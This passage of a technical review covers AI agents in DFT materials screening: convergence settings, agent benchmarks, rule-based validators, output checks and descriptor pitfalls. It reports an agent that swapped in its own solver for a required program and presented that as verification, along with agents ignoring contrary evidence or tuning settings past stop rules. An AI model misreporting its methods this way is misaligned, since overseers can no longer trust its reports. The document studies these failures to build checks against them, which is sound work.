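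The right tolerance depends on what the calculation is for. Hu and colleagues, who built TritonDFT, associate 1 meV/atom with relative stability and defect energies, 10 meV/atom with standard high-throughput work on structures and bands, and 20 meV/atom with coarse filtering. A 20 meV/atom tolerance is too loose for a compound like AB, which was only 25 meV/atom above the hull in the earlier example, because the comparison can be off by 40 meV/atom if the errors in the energies of the candidate and its competitors have opposite signs.

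"Converged" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. A DFT program starts with a guess at the electron distribution and improves it in a loop until it stops changing, then reports that the calculation has converged. This message applies only to the loop at the chosen cutoff and mesh, so a calculation with a mesh that is far too coarse will also produce it.

### Why compared calculations need compatible settings

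Most numbers in a screen are differences between calculations. In total energies per atom, the energy of AB above the hull is

E(AB) − [¼ E(A) + ¾ E(AB2)] = 25 meV/atom

The energy of element B cancels out. If the three energies contain errors δ, the error in the result is

δ(AB) − ¼ δ(A) − ¾ δ(AB2)

If a low cutoff makes all three energies 30 meV/atom too high, the errors cancel and the result is still 25 meV/atom. But suppose the agent computes AB with a high cutoff and takes A and AB2 from older calculations that used the low one. The energy of the competing mixture is then 30 meV/atom too high, while AB's is not, so AB comes out at 25 − 30 = −5 meV/atom. AB appears to lie below the hull and joins the shortlist because the agent used a higher cutoff for it than for A and AB2.

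In real materials, the errors only partly cancel because a low cutoff affects some elements much more than others. An agent therefore needs settings that are both compatible and reasonably converged.

For calculations to be compatible, the functional, the pseudopotentials, the cutoff, the U value for each element and any van der Waals correction should be the same throughout. The k-point meshes should have the same density, which means fewer points for larger cells. The magnetic order can differ between compounds, because each compound should have its most stable order. If the competing energies come from a database, the agent has to use that database's settings for its candidate or recompute those energies with its own settings.

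Physical settings can cause larger errors than a low cutoff. Adding a Hubbard U shifts the total energy, often by far more than 30 meV/atom, so energies computed with and without it are not directly comparable. The Materials Project adjusts its energies for this shift, but the adjustment is suitable only for the U values and pseudopotentials it was fitted to.

Settings can also become inconsistent between jobs when an agent repairs a failed one. In the platinum study, seven of DREAMS-DFT's eight production jobs failed. A convergence agent read their files and suggested changes, including wider smearing and smaller updates in the electron loop, and all the jobs finished after two rounds of repair. The study's result was a difference between values from several of these jobs, so changing the settings of only the failed jobs would have made it invalid. According to Wang and colleagues' project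 page, the system applied each change to every related calculation.

### How often agents choose the right settings

*CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, with 94 tasks drawn from 15 published studies. The researchers ran the computationally demanding simulations in advance, so they could grade an agent's input files without running them. The agent prepares inputs in 30 tasks, analyses finished outputs in 29, and runs a lighter calculation itself in 35.

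Fixed rules, rather than a language model, grade the agent's answers. For example, the rule for a cutoff accepts any value above a minimum, and the rules check spin polarisation only for magnetic materials. The median task has 12 checks, and the agent must pass all of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules can reject a correct answer, and they corrected several such cases during their failure analysis.

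Nine models passed between 62.8% and 97.9% of the tasks when the prompt described the method in full. The researchers also chained tasks into eight workflows, in which the agent ran every calculation itself within five hours. They ran each workflow three times with the full prompt and three times with a reduced prompt that left out the advice on method.

| Model | Single tasks, full guidance (of 94) | Workflows, full guidance (of 24) | Workflows, reduced guidance (of 24) |
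|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92 | not run | not run |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 24 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90 | 24 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85 | 22 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84 | 19 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64 | 13 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62 | 16 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | not run | not run |

Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest score, but this is misleading because it failed to finish 34 tasks within the one-hour limit. When it was given 2.5 hours for those tasks, its total rose to 86.

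Longer workflows and reduced guidance each hurt the weaker models. On the 52 tasks that had a reduced-guidance version, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 9 percentage points with less guidance, and its workflow score was 21 points below its single-task score. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 7 points with less guidance and 11 in workflows, but 36 with both. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell only with both, by 13 points. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon passed every fully guided workflow but failed 3 of 24 with reduced guidance. Eight workflows are a small sample, but workflows with reduced guidance most resemble a real screen, because the agent has to choose the method and carry it through many steps.

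Preparing inputs was the hardest kind of task for the four agents that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely. The agents used three models, with GPT-5.6 Sol running in two harnesses. They passed 36.7 to 76.7% of the input-preparation tasks, while the three stronger agents passed at least 96.6% of the other two kinds. During input preparation, the agents could not run the main simulation, so they saw no error messages, which probably explains part of the gap.

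Agents built on different models also wrote the same wrong input on six tasks. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on how the programs work.

| Calculation | What the agents wrote | What it needed | Agents that made the error | Would running it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted WS2/WSe2 bilayer in LAMMPS | Two element names in the line for the forces between layers | Six names, one per atom type | All four | Yes, LAMMPS would stop |
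| WS2/WSe2 bilayer in VASP | No van der Waals correction | A correction | All four | No |
| Magnetic couplings in CrN | File names ending in "up" and "dn" | The names that VASP writes, ending in 1 and 2 | DeepSeek and both GPT agents | Yes, the next program would not find its files |
| Magnetic simulation of CrN in VAMPIRE | No category for each group of chromium atoms, so the program builds only one group | A category for each group | DeepSeek and both GPT agents | Probably not |
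| V2CoAl, and CrN with a Hubbard U, in VASP (two tasks) | LASPH, a correction for non-spherical electron density near nuclei, left off | LASPH switched on | DeepSeek and Gemini | No |

Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to practical knowledge missing from the manuals. For the LAMMPS line, the manual's example has two atom types and does not state how many names to give, so the agents copied it. The same mistake occurred in all 15 repeated trials with three models.

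The newest models probably no longer make most of these errors. GPT-6.2 Astra failed only two of the 94 tasks, so it passed at least 28 of the 30 that involved preparing inputs and at least four of the six in the table.

Earlier benchmarks show in more detail which settings are hard. In *INCARBench*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 19 model configurations on writing INCAR files for 48 materials, with four types of calculation each. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 84.7% averaged over physical and numerical settings. Nearly all models scored much lower when every critical setting in a file had to be right. Errors were concentrated in oxides that need a Hubbard U, magnetic materials, and the van der Waals settings of layered materials. Some models were better at reproducing common numerical values than at selecting the right physical settings. The reference files came from Materials Project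 calculations, so a defensible alternative could be marked wrong.

Hu and colleagues found the same weaknesses using DFTBench, a set of 68 materials. Of these, 39 needed spin polarisation, a Hubbard U, a van der Waals correction or a similar setting, and no model met more than 53.8% of these requirements. Every model passed on fewer than 6% of the magnetic materials. The newest model tested was GPT 5.2, so the percentages are out of date, but they show which settings a check should cover first.

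### Rule-based validators and fixed protocols

A validator is ordinary code that compares the input files with a list of rules. Vegh and colleagues' LatticeMind has the most thoroughly tested one. Before writing any files, a supervisor agent draws up what they call a workflow contract, which lists the stages of the calculation, the files that pass between them and the checks that each stage must satisfy. Other agents write the inputs. The validator then checks that:

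- the program accepts every setting name, and each value has the right type
- the input contains all the settings that this type of calculation requires
- the pseudopotential files are where the input says
- each stage reads the right file from the stage before
- the path for a band-structure calculation follows the program's conventions
- the geometry meets some simple limits

If a check fails, the error goes back to the agent that wrote the file, and the DFT program does not start until the checks pass. After a fixed number of attempts, the system stops.

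To find out which parts mattered, the researchers ran versions of the system on 23 cases, three times each, with GPT-5.4-mini. The model alone passed none, and documentation raised the pass rate to only 1.4%. The rate rose to 58.0% with the contract, to 79.7% when the system also rejected invalid projects, and to 100% when it repaired them before the run. Removing the validator from the full system also disabled repair, which depends on it, and the rate fell back to 58.0%.

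The alternative is to run the job and repair it if it fails. With this approach, 71.0% of the 69 runs passed, and each success used about 102,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate), against 49,000 for the full system. Repair started in only 14 runs and fixed 5 of them. Of the 20 runs that did not pass, 11 never triggered a repair, most likely because the system did not detect a failure.

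The perfect score applies to errors the rules were written to find. The missing files and unsupported settings in the benchmark are mostly bookkeeping mistakes. A rule can check that U is a number, but not that 4 eV suits a particular oxide. Vegh and colleagues also leave convergence to real test runs, because nobody knows the right mesh for a new material in advance.

Rules can still include some physics once someone has noticed the error. One line of code could require LASPH for any compound with a 3d metal such as iron or chromium, and a program that finds separate sheets in a crystal could require a van der Waals correction. These rules would have caught three of the six shared errors in CompMat-Bench with almost no effort. The main work is keeping the list up to date.

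Fixed protocols take the choice of settings away from the agent. *Accurate and efficient protocols for high-throughput first-principles materials simulations* (de Miranda Nascimento, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of smearing and k-point meshes on a wide range of crystals. Its protocols supply both settings for a chosen balance of precision and computing time, with estimates of the average error in energies and forces. The error for an unusual material may be larger than the average, so that material may still need its own test. *Masgent* (Liu, Yang and Zhong, 2026) combines standard VASP templates with tool definitions that reject invalid arguments, such as an impossible chemical formula. Its agent also prepares convergence tests, but leaves the user to run VASP and diagnose subtle errors.

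In Yuan and Hautier's campaign on defects, all five agents followed the same fixed version of the written instructions, and the researchers recorded departures from the defaults, including the choice of PBE and smaller sets of defects. The system's rules require every job to go through one shared submission tool, which blocks any job that fails a check. These measures made the five sets of results easier to compare but did not show that they were accurate. Yuan and Hautier note that reference-quality values would need careful convergence tests.

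One task in *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in theoretical physics, fixes the cell, functional, pseudopotentials and cutoffs, and forbids the agent to substitute values it considers better. The agent must also run extra calculations with other cutoffs and meshes as convergence checks, but it must not replace the main results with theirs. The same rule would be useful in a screen, because an agent could report that the protocol is too coarse for some material while still computing that material's main results with the same settings as the rest.

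### Agents that test convergence

DREAMS-DFT chooses settings by measuring convergence instead of looking them up. For 27 elemental crystals, its DFT agent first varied the cutoff with a fine mesh, then varied the mesh at a cutoff of 120 rydbergs (about 1,630 eV). The reference calculation used the strictest values of both. The system set its own tolerance of 1 meV/atom and chose cutoffs between 40 and 70 rydbergs. The resulting lattice constants, which give the size of the repeating cell, differed from a human expert's by 0.36% to 1.00% on average, depending on the crystal type.

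The test on platinum was harder, and DREAMS-DFT's 0.104 eV was close to the expert's 0.108 eV (0.1078 on the later project page). The prompt included a literature value of 0.24 eV and an instruction to explain any disagreement or try to improve accuracy. The result was far from 0.24 eV, so the system probably did not just adjust its settings until it matched the prompt. Even so, a test without the expected answer in the prompt would be more convincing.

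A convergence agent can also choose looser settings than an expert would. After its repairs, DREAMS-DFT used a smearing width of 0.02 rydbergs where the expert used 0.01, and stopped the electron loop at a tolerance ten times looser. Wang and colleagues suggest that these choices explain the small remaining difference. The difference mattered little here, but it could change a ranking decided by a few meV/atom.

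One way to prevent this is to have code judge convergence instead of the model. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, code calculates whether a result has converged before the agent sees it. The agent may then raise the cutoff, enlarge the basis set (the functions that describe the electrons), refine the mesh or stop. It steps through fixed lists of values, and the code rejects any proposal that would reduce the computation required. A small model can do this job because the worst it can do is waste computing time or stop too soon, and the convergence check would reveal an early stop.

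TritonDFT needs less computation but is riskier, because it doesn't run a full series of tests. Its agent proposes settings, estimates how far the result will be from the user's accuracy target, and revises the settings. It does check whether the electron loop finished, but as explained above, a finished loop is no evidence that the mesh is fine enough.

To test these choices, Hu and colleagues used more than 500 processor-hours on manual convergence tests for DFTBench and recorded the settings that met each accuracy target with the least compute. GPT 5.2 met the 20 meV/atom target for 70.5% of materials, but its calculations used about 14 times as much compute as the reference settings. It met the 1 meV/atom target for 47.1% of materials, with about 4 times the reference compute. At 20 meV/atom, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged no more than 1.6 times the reference compute but met the target for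 only 9.0% of materials. In selected cases, repeatedly revising the settings cut GPT 5.2's compute by up to a factor of 4.1. The newer models in CompMat-Bench would very likely do better, but nobody has reported their results on this test.

Testing convergence for each material is practical for a shortlist. The manual tests averaged a little over 7 processor-hours per material, so a screen of 1,000 similar materials would need more than 7,000 processor-hours. A sensible compromise is to test a few materials of each chemical type, use the strictest settings they require for the whole group, and then test each finalist separately. Even a thorough convergence test misses errors in the physical settings. For example, a bilayer calculation without a van der Waals correction converges smoothly to the wrong layer spacing.

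### Small trial runs

A trial run starts the real program on the real input and stops it early. TritonDFT does this for up to 30 seconds to count the k-points and estimate memory use, then divides the job among processors. How it divides the job still depends on the model. In Hu and colleagues' tests, some models' choices made relaxations up to 16% faster than the default, while the worst choice made them about 44% slower.

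The same half-minute can reveal a misspelled setting, a missing file or a job too large for the machine. CompMat-Bench gives some idea of how much this helps. Among the three models that Zhang and colleagues analysed in detail, all 18 failures from misusing software came in tasks where the agent prepared inputs without running them. None came in the 144 workflow runs, where the agents could run the programs and fix what broke. Fifty of those runs still failed, 38 because of scientific errors, such as a wrong physical choice or a sign mistake, and almost all of the other 12 because of time limits.

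Trial runs would therefore catch the two shared errors in the table that stop a program, but not the missing van der Waals correction or the LASPH setting. A validator could catch all four without running the DFT program, if someone had written the rules for them. A trial run, however, needs no list of known mistakes, because the program rejects the input.

Running a full calculation on a material whose properties are well measured can expose some of the remaining errors. If the screen covers layered compounds, the agent could first relax MoS2 with the settings it plans to use and compare the calculated layer spacing with experiment. For magnetic oxides, it could check the magnetic order and band gap of NiO. This requires one complete job per class of material, and it works only if modeling the known material involves the same physics as modeling the candidates.

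## Checking finished calculations

A job scheduler, which runs jobs on a shared computer, records whether a DFT program ended normally, but not whether its result is valid. Of the 11 VASP runs that failed in Yuan and Hautier's defect campaign, four had errors in the solver for the electron states and seven in the routine that decides how far to move the atoms. A separate check then found a calculation on Sb2Se3 that had exited successfully although its electron loop had not converged. VASP limits how many times it repeats that loop, and it can continue past an unconverged loop and still end normally.

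A job can also converge perfectly with the wrong input. Vegh and colleagues give the example of a geometry file left over from a previous relaxation. To prevent such mix-ups, *DefectSkills* (Yuan, Zhu and Hautier, 2026) sets rules for agents that calculate point defects, which are missing, swapped or extra atoms in a crystal. Before analysing any result, the agent must trace each structure to the relaxation that produced it, compare checksums of copied files, and confirm that the input and output files belong to the same job. It must also check that the final energy is the same in both files where VASP writes it.

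### Electronic and force convergence

In a relaxation, an outer loop moves the atoms, and the electron loop runs again after each move. Under the DefectSkills rules, a relaxation is complete only if both loops converged, the largest force is at most 0.01 eV per ångström (eV/Å) and the program ended normally. Each run may move the atoms at most 200 times, so it can stop with the forces still too high.

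The force threshold has to suit the material. Near its lowest-energy position, an atom behaves roughly like a weight on a spring, so a leftover force F causes errors of about

Position error = F / k

Energy error = F² / 2k

where k is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose F is 0.02 eV/Å. For a stiff bond with k = 10 eV/Å², the atom is 0.002 Å out of place and the energy is 0.02 meV too high. For a soft motion with k = 0.05 eV/Å², such as one layer sliding over another, the errors are 0.4 Å and 4 meV. An energy error of 4 meV may not matter in a coarse screen, but 0.4 Å is a large error in the structure.

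*AutoDFT* (2026) describes an agent system for VASP that uses numerical rules to find problems in a job's log. The system flags a relaxation if:

- the electron loop needed at least 60 steps, the default limit, in each of the last three moves of the atoms
- the energy switched between rising and falling at least five times in the last ten moves, with little or no net decrease
- the energy changed by less than 0.0001 eV in at least 16 of the last 20 moves, but the largest force is still above the threshold
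- the energy is positive after the first three moves
- the largest force exceeds 100 eV/Å

The third rule is useful because such a relaxation looks finished to anyone who checks only the energy.

Forces also vanish at a saddle point, where the energy is at a minimum in most directions but at a maximum along one. To rule out a saddle point, an agent can compute the crystal's vibrations. An imaginary frequency means the energy falls when the atoms move along that vibration, so the structure is not stable. In a search for a reaction's energy barrier, however, exactly one imaginary frequency is the correct result. *TSAgent* (2026) presents a system for such searches that reports success only after a physical test confirms a saddle point. Ordinary code extracts the numbers, because an agent reading thousands of lines of output might invent values. A second agent examines pictures of the reaction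 path for geometries that look wrong.

### The magnetic state and the structure

A DFT calculation can pass a convergence test and still end in the wrong magnetic state. This can happen with CoO2, the charged form of the battery material discussed earlier. *Exploring the magnetic landscape of easily-exfoliable two-dimensional materials* (2025) maps the solutions that DFT finds for a single layer of CoO2. With PBE there are only a few, and all the spins align in the one with the lowest energy. With a Hubbard U there are many more, often close in energy, so the program is more likely to settle in one that is not the lowest.

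The first check is to count electrons. Cobalt in CoO2 nominally has a charge of 4+, which leaves five d electrons. In the low-spin state that experiments indicate, one of them is unpaired and the magnetic moment should be about 1 Bohr magneton. In a high-spin state, all five are unpaired and the moment would be about 5. The agent can compare these values with the final moments in the output, although bonding to oxygen shifts the moments somewhat.

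A calculation can give the right magnetic moment without finding the lowest-energy solution, so calculations on a magnetic material also need to start from several different states. The researchers who mapped CoO2 did this for 228 candidate magnetic layers by controlling which d orbitals the electrons occupied. They characterised 194 and discarded 34 that turned out to be nonmagnetic or had convergence problems.

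Relaxation can also turn one structure into another, so the agent should compare the cell volume, the symmetry and each atom's neighbours before and after. Vegh and colleagues cite a difficult screen of newly designed metal complexes in which only 22% of 6,336 relaxations finished with a valid structure.

A large structural change during a calculation can be an error or a real effect. According to *Assessing the magnetic states and the accuracy of first-principles Hubbard corrections* (2026), bulk CoO2 became strongly distorted when relaxed with Hubbard corrections, contrary to experiment. However, atoms around a defect often move a long way and break the crystal's symmetry. Under the DefectSkills rules, agents therefore should not treat large movements or lost symmetry alone as a failure.

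### Plausible values and known materials

Impossible values, such as a negative stiffness for a stable crystal, are easy to reject, but unusual values are harder to judge because screening is meant to find unusual materials. Testing the method on a well-measured material helps, but agreement on one property does not show that the others are accurate. For LiCoO2, calculations with the full set of Hubbard corrections gave a cell volume within about 2% of experiment but a band gap of 4.49 eV, compared with a measured 2.1 to 2.7 eV.

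The battery voltage was even more misleading. It depends only on a difference between energies:

Voltage = [E(CoO2) + E(Li) − E(LiCoO2)] / e

Here the energies are per formula unit and e is the elementary charge. The calculated voltages agreed well with experiment, although the structure and electronic state of CoO2 were wrong. This can happen because a small error in energy changes the voltage very little. If a calculation on CoO2 converges to a magnetic state 50 meV above the lowest one, the voltage rises by only 0.05 V, about 1% of the roughly 4 V that such a battery delivers. Someone who needs only the voltage could accept that error. But an agent that also took the band gap or the magnetic moments from the same calculation would get them wrong, so a reference test should cover each kind of property that the screen uses.

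### Wannier spreads in chromium nitride

A warning sign in the output helps only if the agent recognises it. In one workflow in Zhang and colleagues' CompMat-Bench, the agent has to calculate the energies of magnons (waves in a material's pattern of spins) in chromium nitride (CrN). It first computes the magnetic state with DFT and converts the result into Wannier functions (localised orbitals). It then uses these functions to derive four exchange constants, which measure how strongly pairs of chromium spins influence each other, and calculates the magnon energies from the constants.

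The Wannier spread is the average squared distance of an electron from the centre of its Wannier function, so a large spread means that the function is poorly localised. In runs that passed, the spreads were 25 to 28 Å². Fifteen runs failed, and nine of these had used unsuitable settings to build the Wannier functions. In those nine, either the spreads reached 105 to 215 Å² or the step that separates overlapping energy bands did not converge. The resulting exchange constants were off by up to 116%. An error of 116% means that a constant has either more than doubled or changed sign, and a change of sign would wrongly switch the predicted alignment of two spins between parallel and opposite.

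In all nine runs, the problem was visible in the output of Wannier90, the program that builds the functions, but the agent calculated the exchange constants without changing the settings. Zhang and colleagues suspect a lack of practical knowledge, as they did with the shared input errors. Alternatively, the models may have known what a normal spread looks like but not compared the output with it. Repeating the runs with an expected range in the instructions would help distinguish the two explanations. The newest models may have less trouble, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon always passed this workflow when given full guidance.

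### An agent's errors in a defect calculation

Yuan and colleagues tested the DefectSkills rules on BaCd2P2, a candidate solar absorber, and published the results in November 2026. The agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort. Its main task was to calculate how much energy each defect takes to form:

Formation energy = E(defect) − E(host) − Σ nᵢμᵢ + q(E(VBM) + E(F)) + correction

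The first two terms are the energies of a large cell with and without the defect. The sum accounts for atoms added or removed, where nᵢ is the number of atoms of element i (positive if added) and μᵢ is the energy per atom of their source. The next term accounts for the electrons that a defect of charge q has lost. E(VBM) is the energy at the top of the highest filled band, and E(F), the Fermi level, is measured from it. The correction removes errors caused by the limited size of the cell. These terms come from several sets of calculations, so one misplaced file can make the result wrong.

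The researchers chose the defects and the main settings and answered the agent's questions. The agent completed calculations on 26 candidate phases and 29 charge states of seven kinds of defect. It then worked out the conditions under which BaCd2P2 is stable, the formation energies, and the Fermi level after heating to 1,000 kelvin and rapid cooling to 300. The results, from a 90-atom cell, agreed qualitatively with the group's earlier calculations in a 240-atom cell.

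The researchers had to intervene over three main errors:

- **Restart.** When a calculation became numerically unstable, the agent restarted it from the last saved structure, which the instability could have damaged. The researchers had it restart from the original structure with a different algorithm for the electrons.
- **Directory.** The agent created a folder for continuing a relaxation inside the folders meant for final energy calculations, and tried to prepare a final calculation there. Later steps could then have missed the result or read the wrong file.
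- **Analysis method.** The instructions required a particular program, py-sc-fermi, to find the Fermi level. The agent wrote its own solver instead, then presented a second calculation with custom code as verification of the required method.

The third error is the most serious because the agent's report was false. Anyone who read only the report would have believed the required method had confirmed the answer. Fixed code that controls restarts and folder names can prevent the first two errors fairly easily. To catch the third, code could record which program produced each number and compare that record with the instructions.

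This was a single demonstration, so it gives no error rate, and higher reasoning effort might have helped. Yuan and colleagues used the errors to improve the rules. Yuan and Hautier's later campaign on five materials also followed DefectSkills, and its VASP outputs passed the checks on individual calculations. But the researcher let the agents report all 109 defect configurations without a final validation of the analysis, and some charge corrections and band-edge choices were still unresolved. This made the formation energies less certain than the finished VASP jobs might suggest.

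### How agents treat contrary evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents use the evidence they collect. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, with tasks that included simulating molecules, building catalyst surfaces and identifying unknown compounds. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two harnesses.

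For 626 of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps of the agent's reasoning as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and marked the links between them. Code then searched the resulting graphs for patterns such as evidence that led to no further step. Three experts checked 25 of the runs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

Agents left evidence unused in 68% of the runs and never revised a belief in 71%. They revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26%. In tasks with a set procedure, which most resemble a DFT screen, the share with unused evidence was 82%. The models differed considerably:

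| Share of runs in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never revised a belief | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Made a claim that it never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |

These figures are not error rates, because an agent whose first idea is right has no reason to revise it. The best agents came close to full marks on some of the guided procedures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest model but left evidence unused most often, probably because it gathered more. Still, judging by these figures, a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent would have noticed a wrong one.

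Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that better harnesses cannot fix the problem. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the choice of harness for 1.5%. However, their two harnesses differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. Neither resembled LatticeMind, where fixed checks and repairs made a very large difference to the success rate. Their result is a good reason not to rely on an agent to notice anomalies by itself, but it does not show that outside checks are useless.

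All three models are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. It ran each agent on the original data, on data with the key evidence removed, and on data edited to support a different answer.

Agents running the three Claude models got 95% of the questions right with the original data and 83% with no data. They answered correctly and also responded properly to both changes in only 41% of cases. When the evidence was missing, the agents said so in 35% of runs, but in most of those they still gave the original answer. This is partly because the multiple-choice format pushes an agent to pick an option.

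Prior knowledge was probably a major cause. On ten of the questions, replacing gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. A materials agent could similarly report the published band gap of a compound when its own calculation gives another value. It is safer for code to copy the number from the output file into the report.

Physics and materials agents have made related mistakes. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes five agents that all rejected a false claim about particle signals when their data contradicted it. One then defended its own choice with a timing spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although it had measured 6.73 nanoseconds. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) found that at least ten of sixteen agents recorded warning signs about their best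 material and explained them away.

One possible remedy is to make agents write down what they expect. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tests a protocol in which the agent records how strongly it believes each hypothesis and updates that belief after a test. The agent never did this explicitly without the protocol, but with it, 78% of the steps that followed new evidence were statements of belief. In a materials screen, the agent could record the expected magnetic moment, cell volume and range of band gaps before the job starts, and code could then compare them with the output.

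### Stop rules and judgment

Code can detect most of the anomalies in this section. Some have only one sensible response, so a rule can stop the workflow automatically. Others can be an error or a real property of the material, so a rule should hold the result until someone examines it. The division below is a judgment based on the cases above.

| Anomaly | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The electron loop or the forces did not converge | Stop | The calculation is unfinished |
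| Energies or forces are infinite, undefined or absurdly large | Stop | The atoms may overlap or the solver may have failed |
| The atom count changed, or files come from different jobs | Stop | The result belongs to another calculation |
| The analysis used a different program from the one required | Stop | The report would describe the wrong method |
| Wannier90 did not finish separating the bands | Stop | The exchange constants depend on this step |
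| The Wannier spread is several times that of similar materials | Hold | The normal range depends on the material and the chosen orbitals |
| The magnetic moments differ from the intended ones | Hold | The new state may have a lower energy |
| The volume or symmetry changed a great deal | Hold | The original structure may really be unstable |
| A reference material disagrees with experiment | Hold | The cause may be an error or a known limit of the functional |

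A stop rule also needs to limit what the agent may do next. Otherwise, the agent may change settings until the rule no longer triggers. The DefectSkills rules allow an agent to restart a relaxation from scratch in only three cases: infinite or undefined energies or forces, a failure of the numerical solver, or an unreadable saved structure. The agent may then change only the algorithm for the electrons. If a calculation other than a relaxation still fails after that change, the agent must report the failure and wait for instructions.

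Holding every unusual result for review would overwhelm the reviewers of a large screen. If 5% of 10,000 materials triggered a hold, someone would have to examine 500 cases. It makes sense to start with materials that passed the screen or narrowly missed it, because correcting their results is most likely to change the shortlist. For the rest, the agent can list each anomaly in its report and mark the value as unverified.

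## Testing the descriptors that agents choose

A screen can pick the wrong materials even if every calculation in it is correct, because most screens rank materials by a descriptor and not by the property people care about, such as how fast a catalyst works. When an agent chooses the descriptor, someone has to check that ranking by it picks the right materials.

### How a descriptor stands in for a property

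A common descriptor for catalysts is the adsorption energy, which measures how strongly a molecule binds to a surface:

Adsorption energy = E(surface with molecule) − E(surface) − E(molecule)

A more negative adsorption energy means stronger binding. A good catalyst holds a molecule firmly enough for it to react but loosely enough to release the product, so a screen accepts values within a range. Catalyst-Agent, built by Chandrasekhar and colleagues, searched for surfaces that turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. It required an adsorption energy between −0.82 and −0.52 eV for carbon monoxide. For hydrogen, it required at least 0.33 eV, because a surface that binds hydrogen easily tends to make hydrogen gas instead.

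The d-band centre takes even less work, because it needs only the clean surface. It is the average energy of the metal's d states:

d-band centre = ∫ E n(E) dE / ∫ n(E) dE

Here n(E) is the number of d states at energy E. A lower d-band centre generally means weaker adsorption, as *Universal band center model for the HER activity of non-metal site* (2025) explains, but the rule assumes a metal site with a continuous band of d states. An agent that ranks catalysts by d-band centre relies on the d-band centre predicting the adsorption energy and on the adsorption energy predicting the catalyst's activity.

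Other descriptors have no theory linking them to the property, so a model learns the link from data. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Chemical Knowledge into Executable Descriptors for Materials Prediction*, used this approach to predict whether a crystal can be synthesised. They asked a language model 1,000 times for ten rules of thumb, grouped the 10,000 answers into 50 rules, and had another model write a short program for each. A random forest (an average over many decision trees) then learned from about 90,000 crystals how to combine the outputs of the 50 programs. The rules that the language model suggested most often were not the most useful ones, so there is no reason to trust an agent's first idea for a descriptor more than its later ones.

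### Three ways a descriptor can fail

*The descriptor may not track the property at all.* *Orbital-interaction-aware deep learning model for efficient surface chemistry simulations* (2025) reports that the usual rule, that a higher d-band centre means stronger binding, fails for hydrogen on the compound Pt3Y. The rule wrongly predicts stronger binding to yttrium, where the d-band centre is 0.23 eV, than to platinum, where it is −0.32 eV, because binding there depends mainly on the conduction band. The rule also fails on common silver and gold surfaces. Computing the d-band centre more accurately would not correct the predictions in any of these cases.

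*A descriptor may track the property only in one family of materials.* On many metals, the adsorption energies of related molecules rise and fall together, so a screen can compute one and infer the others. *Going Beyond the d-band Center to Design Intermetallic Catalysts for Nitrogen Reduction* (Agharezaei and Ghuman, 2026) tested this on 47 ordered compounds of two metals, with about 1,200 adsorption structures. The energies of N2 and N2H were still correlated with each other, but their correlation with ammonia's was largely lost because a molecule could touch two different metals at once. An agent that applied the rule from pure metals would therefore misjudge how easily these compounds release ammonia.

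*Its computed value may be biased.* PBE tends to underestimate band gaps, so a filter for PBE gaps of 1 to 2 eV would reject Sr2ZnP2, the compound from the earlier solar-cell search (0.80 eV with PBE, 1.50 eV with TB-mBJ). The agent can't fully correct this by shifting the filter, because the error varies between materials and can also change their ranking.

To tell these failures apart, an agent can plot the descriptor against trusted values of the property for a few dozen materials from several families. If there is no trend even within a family, the descriptor doesn't track the property. If each family has its own trend, the descriptor should not be used to compare families. If all the points follow one line that is shifted from the expected one, the descriptor values are biased and a correction may be enough.

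### Trying many descriptors

A few dozen materials are too few if the agent tries hundreds of descriptors and keeps the best. Over n materials, the correlation between a useless descriptor and the property is roughly a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The best of m independent useless descriptors therefore has a correlation of about

Best chance correlation ≈ (expected maximum of m standard normal draws) / √n

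With 200 descriptors and 30 materials, the best chance correlation is about 0.50 (the expected maximum, 2.75, divided by √30, or 5.48). A standard significance test that assumes only one descriptor was tried would give that result a p-value of about 0.005, which looks convincing. If the agent also accepts negative correlations, the best one is slightly stronger.

| Useless descriptors tried | 30 materials | 180 materials | 1,000 materials |
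|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Real descriptors overlap, which reduces the effective number of tests, but agents increase it by also trying logarithms, ratios and subsets of the data. An agent can test hundreds of variants in minutes and report only one, so the log should include every variant tested.

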